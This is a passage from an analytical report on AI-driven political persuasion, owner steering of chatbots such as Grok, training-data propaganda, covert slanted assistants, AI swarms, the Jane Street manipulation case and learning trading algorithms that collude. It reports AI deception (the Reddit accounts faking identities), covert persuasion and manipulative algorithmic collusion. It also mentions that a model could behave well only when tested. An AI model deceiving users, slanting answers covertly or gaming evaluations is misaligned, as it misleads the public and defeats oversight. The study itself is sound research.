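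The cost of persuasion shows the same limit. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but far from revolutionary. A chatbot's replies cost very little to generate, so most of the money probably goes on finding people who will talk to it.

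The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory. At least $187 million went on advertisements made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Some of the advertisements were deliberately absurd, such as one showing Democrats in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), one voter said he remembered thinking an advertisement was fake but could not recall what it was about.

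A few campaigns also used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. Tadepalli writes that only 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted by one campaign replied. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messaging would have helped Republicans beat their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements. The advertisements were also one-way messages. In the 2025 study, a conversation with AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, so the midterms mostly tested the weaker method.

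Tadepalli relies mainly on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, for evidence on foreign operations, and that report predates the much more successful Russian and Iranian campaigns. Tadepalli is probably right that chatbots arguing with strangers have not yet changed an election, but this does not show that AI cannot help an influence operation.

### Hidden effects and close contests

One reply to the sceptics is that successful persuasion may be hard to detect. A private conversation leaves almost no public trace, and people rarely know exactly why they changed their minds. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) that some attempts to influence the midterms may not have come to light, and that targets have a reason to keep quiet.

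This is a good reason not to be too confident that AI had no effect, but it isn't evidence that AI had one. A hidden campaign would also have as much trouble getting replies as an open one. Disguise doesn't guarantee success even with people who are already talking to a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a covertly persuasive chatbot shifted opinion by only about one point.

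The stronger reply is that a campaign can win a close contest by moving very few people. Suppose an operator texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent reply, as in the campaign Tadepalli describes, producing 17,000 conversations. If a fifth of these people change sides, roughly the effect that Chen and colleagues measured on tuition, the operator gains 3,400 supporters. If about a seventh of the effect lasts until election day, about 500 remain. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Five hundred people switching from one candidate to the other would have changed that margin by 1,000 votes.

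This calculation relies on assumptions that favour the operator. People probably change their minds about tuition more easily than about a presidential candidate, and those who reply to a political text may already agree with it. The opposing side will also be sending messages. But the calculation shows that a response rate as low as 1.7 per cent might be enough to change the result of a very close election. The operator's main problem is that few elections are that close, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will be.

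A single power would first have to be able to send the million messages. Phone networks and platforms can block accounts that do this, and a better language model doesn't obviously help to get past the blocks. Warning the targets can also make the conversations less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested telling people beforehand that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 British policy questions in the study, by an estimated two points or more on each, whereas a simple label did little. A foreign operator would not give such a warning, so a government or phone company would have to recognise the chatbot first.

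## Influence by whoever owns the AI that people consult

Most of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed had trouble finding an audience. The owner of a popular AI assistant already has one, because people bring the assistant their questions. The owner can influence them just by changing the answers, without fake accounts, invented journalists or advertisements.

The quickest way for an owner to change an AI assistant's answers is through the system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, which users normally don't see. Post-training takes longer but leaves no text that a journalist could read. An owner can also choose what the model learns from and which websites it searches. Companies adjust all of these routinely, so a political change can look like ordinary maintenance.

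None of this requires a monopoly. The best-documented case involves Elon Musk's company xAI, which had several strong competitors at the time. Exclusive control would matter mainly because users who became suspicious would have no equally good assistant to switch to.

### Changes to Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on Musk's social network X. In May 2025 it repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, the country of Musk's birth. xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, was that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day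 and then announced that it would publish Grok's prompts.

In July xAI deliberately changed Grok's prompt, after Musk had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Soon afterwards, xAI also instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

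The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok and compared its answers over time. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. The Decoder notes that the Times took this as a sign that prompts can steer a model only to a limited extent. In the same week Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes an interviewee who explained that language models do not precisely understand their prompts.

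When users asked Grok 4, the next version, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. According to The Decoder, xAI said that nobody had told the model to do this and that it had inferred it should agree with its owner. xAI then added an instruction to reason independently. If xAI's account is right, an assistant can drift towards its owner's politics without anyone deciding that it should.

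These episodes show that an owner can change a chatbot's answers in days at almost no cost. The method is crude enough that outsiders spotted the changes almost at once. Neither the Times' test nor the other reports measured whether Grok's users changed their minds. A patient owner who used post-training instead of blunt instructions would be harder to catch, so the public examples are probably the clumsy ones.

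### State control and inherited bias

In China the state decides what assistants may say about some subjects. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, found that the Chinese model Qwen described the camps where China has interned Uyghurs as "education and vocational training centers" and dismissed questions about them as baseless. *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* cites this as an example of China directing its AI platforms. It is an opinion piece by Vinci, a former CIA officer, but others can easily check Qwen's answers.

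A model can also pick up a government's views when neither its developer nor that government has tried to steer it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this happens in Chinese. They searched a large public training dataset for text that overlapped with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

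To test whether scripted articles change a model's answers, the researchers gave a small open-weight model that knew little Chinese extra training on 6,400 of them. When asked in Chinese, it then gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. In a blind comparison, nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of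 their findings has other possible explanations. The retraining experiment makes their own explanation the most plausible.

Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, praised China in both English and Chinese, and ranked as the most favourable of nine current models in each language.

This suggests a rough way to tell inherited bias from steering. Bias from training text should be strongest in the language of that text, while a policy imposed on the developer should appear in every language. DeepSeek fits the pattern of an imposed policy, although a developer that trained mostly on Chinese text might get a similar result without a state order.

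The distinction matters for a single power because inherited bias gives outsiders some influence over a model they don't own. A model owned by an American monopolist with no interest in Chinese politics would still repeat Beijing's wording to people who asked in Chinese.

### Planting propaganda for chatbots to find

Russia appears to be trying to get the same effect deliberately. Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, is a Russia-backed group of hundreds of websites that published more than 3.6 million stories in dozens of languages in 2024. Few people read the sites. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites the duplicated articles and poor design as signs that the sites are meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies. Researchers call this practice LLM grooming, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

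Whether it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had worded them to get around safety filters, and had counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

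In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a site in the network in 34 answers. Only four of those used the site to support a false claim, but about a third of the rest presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave it more credibility than it deserves.

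Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers concluded that the cause was a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. To see such a citation, a user would have to ask a narrow question on a neglected topic, and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail.

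The low rate is good evidence that NewsGuard's figure was too high for ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that grooming is not the cause, because planted propaganda would work best where chatbots could find little else. Ridl argues that this makes the two sets of findings compatible, and Lawfare describes how a story that has saturated fringe websites can fill such a gap, or data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their test was also small, used only English, and ran on a single day in April 2025. It would mostly catch pages that chatbots found by searching, rather than text that had affected their training.

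Chinese state media seem to influence models more than the Russian network does, probably because their scripted articles make up a large part of all Chinese-language writing about China's leaders. The Russian network's 3.6 million stories are spread over dozens of languages and compete with far more text from other sources. An assistant's owner does not have to compete with other text to influence its answers, and can also choose whether to block a propagandist's websites.

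### An eight-week test of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how a slanted assistant affects people who use it normally. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the slant. The third also used the unslanted chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

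Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 takes someone from the middle past about 14 per cent of other people, and a shift of 0.034 takes them past little more than 1 per cent. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect of the open conversation was equivalent to 21 percentage points and that of the covert argument to 1 percentage point.

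The covert effect may well be zero. With three groups of roughly 1,050 people each, the difference between any two on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about four points. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to distinguish a one-point effect from zero.

The most likely reason for the small effect is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot they use for recipes or homework. An owner could make the assistant raise the subject more often, but that is roughly how people noticed the change to Grok in May 2025.

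The covert method could still change more people's answers in total. If an assistant has 100 million users and the one-point shift is real, a million people change their answer. If the owner instead openly invites all users to a political conversation and 2 per cent accept, two million people take part and 21 per cent of them, or 420,000, change their answer. The covert method changes more answers as long as fewer than about 4.8 per cent of users accept the invitation.

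The 2 per cent is an assumption, but a plausible one. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that more than 3 million campaign texts had led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and its chatbots. At that rate, a little over 1 per cent, the gain from open persuasion would fall to about 245,000. People who already talk to an assistant every day might accept more readily than strangers who get a text.

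The calculation could be wrong in several ways. The true covert effect could be zero, in which case even 100 million users would produce no shift, and the margin of four points would also allow a backlash. An owner gains only from users who disagree with it, so if half already agree, both totals fall by half. The open conversation would lose much of its effect within weeks, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for similar conversations, and nobody knows how long a covert shift would last. Above all, the covert method depends on nobody among 100 million people noticing it. An owner that lost its reputation for honesty could lose far more influence than the campaign had gained.

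*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the view that a mild slant does little. When the researchers explicitly steered a model to argue for a side, it persuaded people. The same model's ordinary informational answers also had a measurable political leaning, but they had no detectable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

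### Advice on questions where people have no firm view

People may be hardest to influence on politics, because many have already made up their minds. An Anthropic experiment with 50 professional analysts suggests that advice at work can sway people more easily. The analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its members. They had to make four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, and each choice had two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the AI would favour, and nobody told the analysts that it was favouring one.

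OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* reports that analysts chose the AI's option 86 per cent of the time, when about half would have been expected without any influence. When the AI opposed a view an analyst already held, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. Some 77 per cent used the AI's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent openly acknowledged it.

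The influence was weaker on the final recommendation. 54 per cent of analysts supported extending the programme when the AI favoured it, compared with 36 per cent when the AI opposed it. By then, the analysts had their calculated results and a threshold to compare them with. Anthropic had deliberately made the AI more opinionated than usual, and 50 people working on an invented problem cannot represent every profession.

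Even so, this experiment is probably more worrying than the eight-week one. A government ministry that used a rival power's assistant to prepare its budget or assess a purchase would make hundreds of such choices, usually without strong prior views. Anthropic also warns that several research teams might reach the same conclusion because their models shared preferences, and that people would mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

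### Swarms of artificial people

An AI swarm creates a false impression of public agreement. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define it as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to detect because they posted the same message on a schedule. In a swarm, one agent could complain about a policy, another could reluctantly agree and a third could supply an anecdote, each with months of earlier posts on unrelated topics such as football.

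People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. A crowd's opinion is informative only if its members reach it independently, so a reader who can't tell that one operator runs a hundred agents will mistake one opinion for a hundred independent ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the resulting harm to democracy depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Some readers may also move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets.

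The argument rests on what swarms could do. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run such operations together first, with people supplying local knowledge and access to platforms. Small open-weight models running on ordinary computers can already write short political posts for invented characters, so the writing does not require the best AI. A leading model might coordinate the agents better, but it would still have to get thousands of accounts past a platform's checks.

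Scale alone does not guarantee influence. During the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An AI swarm that adapted to its readers might spread its posts more evenly among users.

The nearest real test took place on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, when University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. For some comments, another model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous posts. The system then wrote 16 possible replies, had an AI judge choose the best and posted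 it after a random delay.

In about 43 per cent of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience it did not have. Some accounts posed as trauma counsellors or survivors. Nearly 65 per cent of the comments appealed to personal experience, and three quarters cited outside sources. In earlier studies of the forum, most comments by people made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to classify the comments and compared them with people's comments from other discussions, so the contrast is only approximate.

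People on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per AI account. This is evidence that the accounts persuaded people who did not know they were in an experiment, although the forum's members had asked for counter-arguments. A delta does not show whether the change lasted, and some of the other participants may also have been automated.

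The experiment had already finished when the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, although many reports describe it as halted. The moderators made it public on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and that the accounts had profiled them and used invented identities. Reddit's chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers' draft paper was withdrawn, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

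The accounts did not work together to promote a position, so they were not a swarm. But they showed that AI could pass as a series of different people for four months on a forum whose members argue attentively. Someone who owns both a social network and an assistant, as Musk does, would have a further advantage, because they could decide whether to look for their own fake accounts.

### Who would notice a slanted assistant

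Vinci recommends checking one assistant against another, as spies check their sources. This works well for plain facts, since anyone who asked Qwen and an American model about the Uyghur camps would immediately see them disagree. It works less well when assistants share a bias, as Waight and colleagues found for answers in Chinese, because their agreement is then misleading.

A monopoly weakens this check without removing it. Open-weight models a few months behind the leader could still answer most factual questions, so users could compare answers. Comparison would help less with difficult questions, such as whether a proposed tax would pay for itself. If the best model and a weaker one disagreed, most users would reasonably assume that the weaker one was wrong, so the owner could slant the answers that nobody else was competent to check. Customers would also be less likely to leave over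 a scandal if the alternatives were worse.

Outside testing does not depend on rivals in the same way. The Times needed only a list of questions and access to Grok. But testers usually look for an average slant, which would have been hard to find in the eight-week study's chatbot because it argued against each user's opinion. Across users with opposing views, the slants would roughly cancel out. To detect this, testers would have to pose as particular kinds of user over many conversations. An owner could also refuse them access or, if its model was secretly loyal, train the model to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

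Publishing system prompts, as xAI began to do, lets outsiders see one way an owner can steer an AI. It does not show them the training data or post-training, and they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

Staff may know about a slant that outsiders cannot measure. One person can change a prompt alone, but retraining a model to favour a party would normally involve several people, any of whom could tell a journalist. A leak would be less likely if AI did most of the training work, or if the state could classify the project and imprison the leaker.

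## How trading algorithms can manipulate prices or collude

Information-based manipulation changes what people will pay for a share by changing what they believe. False news has occasionally moved whole markets, though usually not for long.

Trade-based manipulation uses trades or orders to mislead other investors. For example, a trader might place a large buy order, intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it, to make demand look strong. Collusion is cooperation between traders who should be competing. It can distort prices even without a false signal, because the traders hold back orders that would have moved the price closer to what the share is worth.

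### Why the law looks for intent

The same trade can be honest or manipulative. Buying a million shares pushes up the price whether the buyer thinks they are cheap or wants others to think so. Regulators therefore usually ask why the trader did it. They treat collusion similarly, looking for messages or other evidence of a shared plan. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, explains that this approach rests on the belief that people would find it hard to keep up collusion without communicating.

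Learning algorithms make both tests harder to apply. A firm may tell a trading program only to make money, and the program may try many kinds of order and repeat whatever is profitable. If misleading other traders is profitable, the program may learn to do it without anyone at the firm having chosen to. Two such programs may also learn to stop competing with each other, without exchanging any messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) calls this AI collusion and argues that existing antitrust enforcement largely fails to address it.

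Some laws depend less on proving intent. The European Union's rule also covers orders that are merely likely to mislead, so a regulator there can sometimes act without proving that anyone meant to. Even where intent matters, once a firm's staff notice that a program earns its profits by distorting a price, continuing to run it is a deliberate choice. This gives firms an incentive not to examine their programs too closely.

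### The Indian case against Jane Street

India's case against Jane Street shows how much one firm can allegedly do by trading alone. Jane Street is an American company that trades with its own money in 45 countries. On 3 July 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), barred four Jane Street companies from the market and impounded 48.4 billion rupees of allegedly illegal gains, about $503 million at the October 2026 exchange rate.

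The case is mainly about Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian banks' shares, and options on that index. These options pay out according to the index's level on a set expiry day. They cost a small fraction of what the shares would cost, so they attract far more trading. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) reports that on 17 January 2024, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the banks' shares, measured by the exposure it gave. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, and many relied on the index to judge what they were worth. Anyone who could move the prices of the bank shares could therefore also move the prices of the options.

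SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this in two stages. Between 9.15 and 11.47 that morning, it bought 43.7 billion rupees ($454 million) of the banks' shares and futures, which are contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date. It accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of the trading in most of these shares. Its buying supported the index, which lowered the price of options that pay out when the index falls. During the same hours, Jane Street used options to bet on a fall, with a position equivalent to 321 billion rupees ($3.3 billion) of shares. In the afternoon it sold nearly all the shares and futures, the index fell, and it made 7.35 billion rupees ($76 million) on the options that day.

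Over the 18 days that SEBI first examined, Jane Street lost 2.0 billion rupees on its trades in the banks' shares and futures and made 44.7 billion on Bank Nifty options. SEBI regards the losses as the cost of moving the index. It alleges that on three of those days the firm used a different method, "extended marking the close", in which a trader pushes the index up or down late on expiry day to improve the final payout on its options. It alleges that the firm did this again on three days in May 2025, despite a caution from the exchange in February.

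Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were conventional index arbitrage, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. An arbitrageur buys whichever of two linked products is too cheap and sells the one that is too expensive. Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the banks' shares sometimes rose when the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm also says SEBI never explained how large a position was too large. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reports that the firm stopped trading for a few weeks after the February caution and resumed when it got no clarification.

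SEBI's best evidence is probably the relative size of the two positions. Ordinary arbitrage would involve roughly equal amounts on each side, but SEBI calculated that the options position on 17 January was 7.3 times as large as the position in shares and futures, so most of the options were a bet that the index would fall. A firm could make such a bet honestly, and the index had already opened about 3 per cent lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. It is harder to explain why a firm betting on a fall would be the largest buyer of the shares.

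Other parts of SEBI's case are weaker. To measure pressure on prices, SEBI added up the difference between each trade's price and the price of the trade before it. By this measure, Jane Street pushed ICICI Bank's share price up by 1,653 rupees in one morning while everybody else pushed it down by 1,659. The share cost about 990 rupees and ended the morning 6 rupees lower, so these totals can't be how far the firm moved the price. They show that the firm repeatedly paid more than the last price, but an honest buyer in a hurry might do the same.

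SEBI also chose the days it examined from the firm's 30 most profitable in Bank Nifty options. If Jane Street traded the same way on other expiry days and lost money, its explanation would be more plausible. SEBI had not yet investigated the other days when it issued the order. Two earlier reviews, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department, found no proof of manipulation, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*.

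No court or tribunal has yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index. The firm deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban later in July 2025, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Its appeal is about whether SEBI must hand over more records, including details of who took the other side of the firm's trades. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. SEBI says its investigation is still open, and SEBI's lawyer has said the regulator would "probably" withdraw the order if the firm could show that it had not manipulated the market.

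The alleged strategy required capital, fast trading systems and an understanding of how the two markets were linked, but nothing in the allegations involves frontier AI. The strategy may not require a very large firm if the shares are obscure enough. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related Indian companies of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less traded shares and profit from options on them, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

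SEBI began looking into Jane Street in April 2024, after the press reported on a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret strategy for trading Indian options. If rivals had been unable to copy the firm's methods, it would have had no reason to sue, and SEBI might have noticed much later.

The case also shows how much the wording of a rule matters. SEBI inferred intent from the pattern of trading, arguing that nothing else reasonably explained buying so many shares and selling them within hours. One of the rules it relies on prohibits "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading, and another prohibits any act that amounts to manipulating a price. If a learning algorithm had discovered the strategy by itself, the first rule would be hard to apply, but SEBI could still try to use the second.

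### What exclusive information is worth

Jane Street's alleged profits depended on misleading other traders. Traders can also profit from information that others lack. The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of this in 1985, and it explains why exclusive information is valuable and why traders would like to collude.

The model has three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what a share is really worth. Uninformed traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sees only the total of all the orders and can't tell who placed them. Heavy buying might mean that somebody has good news, so the market maker raises the price:

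price = prior value + λ × order flow

The prior value is what the share seemed to be worth before trading began, and order flow is total purchases minus total sales. The price impact, λ (lambda), is how much each extra share ordered moves the price. An informed trader who orders more shares therefore earns less on each one.

If *N* traders have the same information and compete, their total expected profit is

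√*N* / (*N* + 1) × σv × σu

σv is the uncertainty about the share's value and σu is the typical size of net uninformed buying or selling, both measured as standard deviations. Suppose σv is $2 and σu is 100,000 shares. The table shows what happens on average when the share is worth $2 more than its prior value.

| Informed traders | Shares they buy in total | Rise in price | Total profit | Profit each |
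|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2, competing | 141,000 | $1.33 | $94,300 | $47,100 |
| 10, competing | 316,000 | $1.82 | $57,500 | $5,750 |
| 10, acting as one | 100,000 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

A single informed trader buys only 100,000 shares because a larger order would push the price too close to the share's real value. An order for 200,000 would raise the price by the full $2 and leave no profit. When ten traders compete, each gains by ordering a little more, and together they push the price up by $1.82.

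A second informed trader barely reduces the total profit but cuts the first trader's profit by more than half. An AI system that found valuable information in public data would therefore be worth far more to its owner if nobody else had an equally good one. Its trades would also make prices more accurate, since the share price would move $1 closer to the share's real value. The owner's profit would come from uninformed traders, because the market maker breaks even on average.

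The ten traders would each earn 74 per cent more by acting as one, but any one of them could earn even more by cheating. If nine of them bought 10,000 shares as agreed and the tenth bought 55,000, the price would rise by $1.45. The cheat would make $30,250 and the others $5,500 each, which is less than they would have made without colluding. They would also struggle to prove that anyone had cheated, because the extra 45,000 shares would look like ordinary uninformed buying, which often varies by 100,000 shares or more.

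### The experiments with learning algorithms

Dou and colleagues tested whether algorithms could overcome this difficulty by themselves. They simulated a market based on Kyle's, in which at least two informed traders repeatedly trade with each other and everyone else, each time in a new asset, and then replaced the informed traders with learning algorithms.

They changed Kyle's market in two other ways. First, they added investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when its price falls below its expected long-term value and selling when it rises above. Second, their market maker tries both to set an accurate price and to avoid holding a large stock of the asset. As a result, prices do not fully reflect the information in the orders, which matters for one of the ways the algorithms collude.

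Each algorithm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of situation and order size. The situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After each trade the algorithm updates a single entry in the table:

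new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The forgetting rate α determines how much weight the latest result gets. With an α of 0.1, an old estimate of 100 and a latest result worth 50 produce a new estimate of 95. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the algorithm values future profits. Usually the algorithm picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. The random choices become rarer and eventually stop.

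The algorithms could not communicate and had no information that they had rivals. They received data only on the situation, their own orders and their own profits.

Dou and colleagues measured collusion against two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the profit traders make when each pursues only its own immediate gain. The cartel benchmark is the profit they would make if they traded as one. In the Kyle example these would be $5,750 and $10,000 per trader, so an average profit of $7,875 would be halfway between the two. An outcome counts as collusive if the algorithms earn more than the competitive benchmark by trading less aggressively on their information, and if any one of them could earn more in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating.

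The algorithms colluded across a wide range of market conditions and learning settings. Dou and colleagues described an earlier version of the study as a qualitative proof of concept, so the conditions under which collusion appeared matter more than the exact profits.

### Collusion by threat

In quiet markets, where uninformed trading varies little, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy, the theory of which economists worked out in the 1980s. All traders trade cautiously as long as the price moves moderately. If it jumps, they treat this as a sign that someone has traded aggressively, and they all trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits. The threat of this punishment makes cautious trading worthwhile for rational traders.

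The algorithms reach the same pattern without understanding it. At first their orders are mostly random, and aggressive trading is the most profitable response to random rivals. As the random choices become rarer, all of them trade aggressively and their profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that a cautious order earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once all of them have learned this, their caution keeps price movements moderate, so caution remains more profitable. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest estimated profit, so they return to it and unintentionally punish each other.

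This works only if traders can infer from the price what the others are doing. When there is a lot of uninformed trading, a jump in the price is weak evidence that anyone cheated, as in the Kyle example. The market also needs plenty of investors who ignore news. Without them, informed traders have to be cautious anyway to avoid giving away their information, so others can't infer enough about their orders from the price to detect cheating.

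### Collusion by bad luck

In noisy markets, or in markets with few investors who ignore news, the algorithms often colluded for a different reason. They gave up on aggressive trading too easily after bad results, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

Suppose that an aggressive order earns 110 or loses 90, depending on what the uninformed traders do, and earns 10 on average. A cautious order reliably earns 8. The algorithm has correctly estimated the aggressive order at 10, and α is 0.1. If we ignore future profits, one loss cuts that estimate to 0, so the algorithm switches to cautious orders and, once it has stopped exploring, never corrects the estimate. One gain would raise the estimate to 20, which is also wrong, but the algorithm would keep placing aggressive orders and later results would correct the error. Mistakes that make aggressive trading look bad therefore last much longer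 than mistakes that make it look good.

When all the algorithms make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of collusion by threat. The two respond differently to changes in the market and in the algorithms:

| | Collusion by threat | Collusion by bad luck |
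|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little uninformed trading and many investors who ignore news | Much uninformed trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore news | Uninformed traders |
| Effect of a quieter market | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of valuing the future more | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |

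Goldstein's later summary adds that collusion disappears at intermediate levels of noise. Prices are then apparently too noisy for the threat to work, but not noisy enough to steer the algorithms away from aggressive trading.

Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate and make it harder to buy or sell without moving the price. Collusion sustained by threats also partly undermines itself. Dou and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that the algorithms need informative prices to monitor each other, but their cautious trading makes prices less informative. They concluded that prices could never be perfectly informative in a market dominated by such algorithms.

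### Algorithms that plan ahead

The algorithms in these experiments only react to past results. Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank also describes experiments with algorithms that use coupled Q-learning to plan. Their behavior was much closer to ordinary market manipulation.

When an asset's real value rose, the planning algorithms bought together and pushed the price well above that value. The simulated market included price followers, traders who buy because a price is rising. The algorithms profited from them as the price rose, then sold together, and the price fell back to the real value. Goldstein (2026) describes this in the accompanying slides as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal. As with collusion, the algorithms coordinated without communicating. People have long run such schemes, but regulators have assumed that a group of traders could hardly do so without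 talking to each other.

This may be the more worrying result, because the algorithms' behaviour became more harmful as they became more capable. Collusion makes prices less accurate and trading more expensive, while coordinated bubbles can also make the market unstable. But the result depends on price followers not learning that sudden rises tend to reverse. If they did, they would stop buying and the algorithms would lose their profits. In real markets some would probably learn, but others might not, as price followers have lost money this way for generations.

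### How far the results carry over

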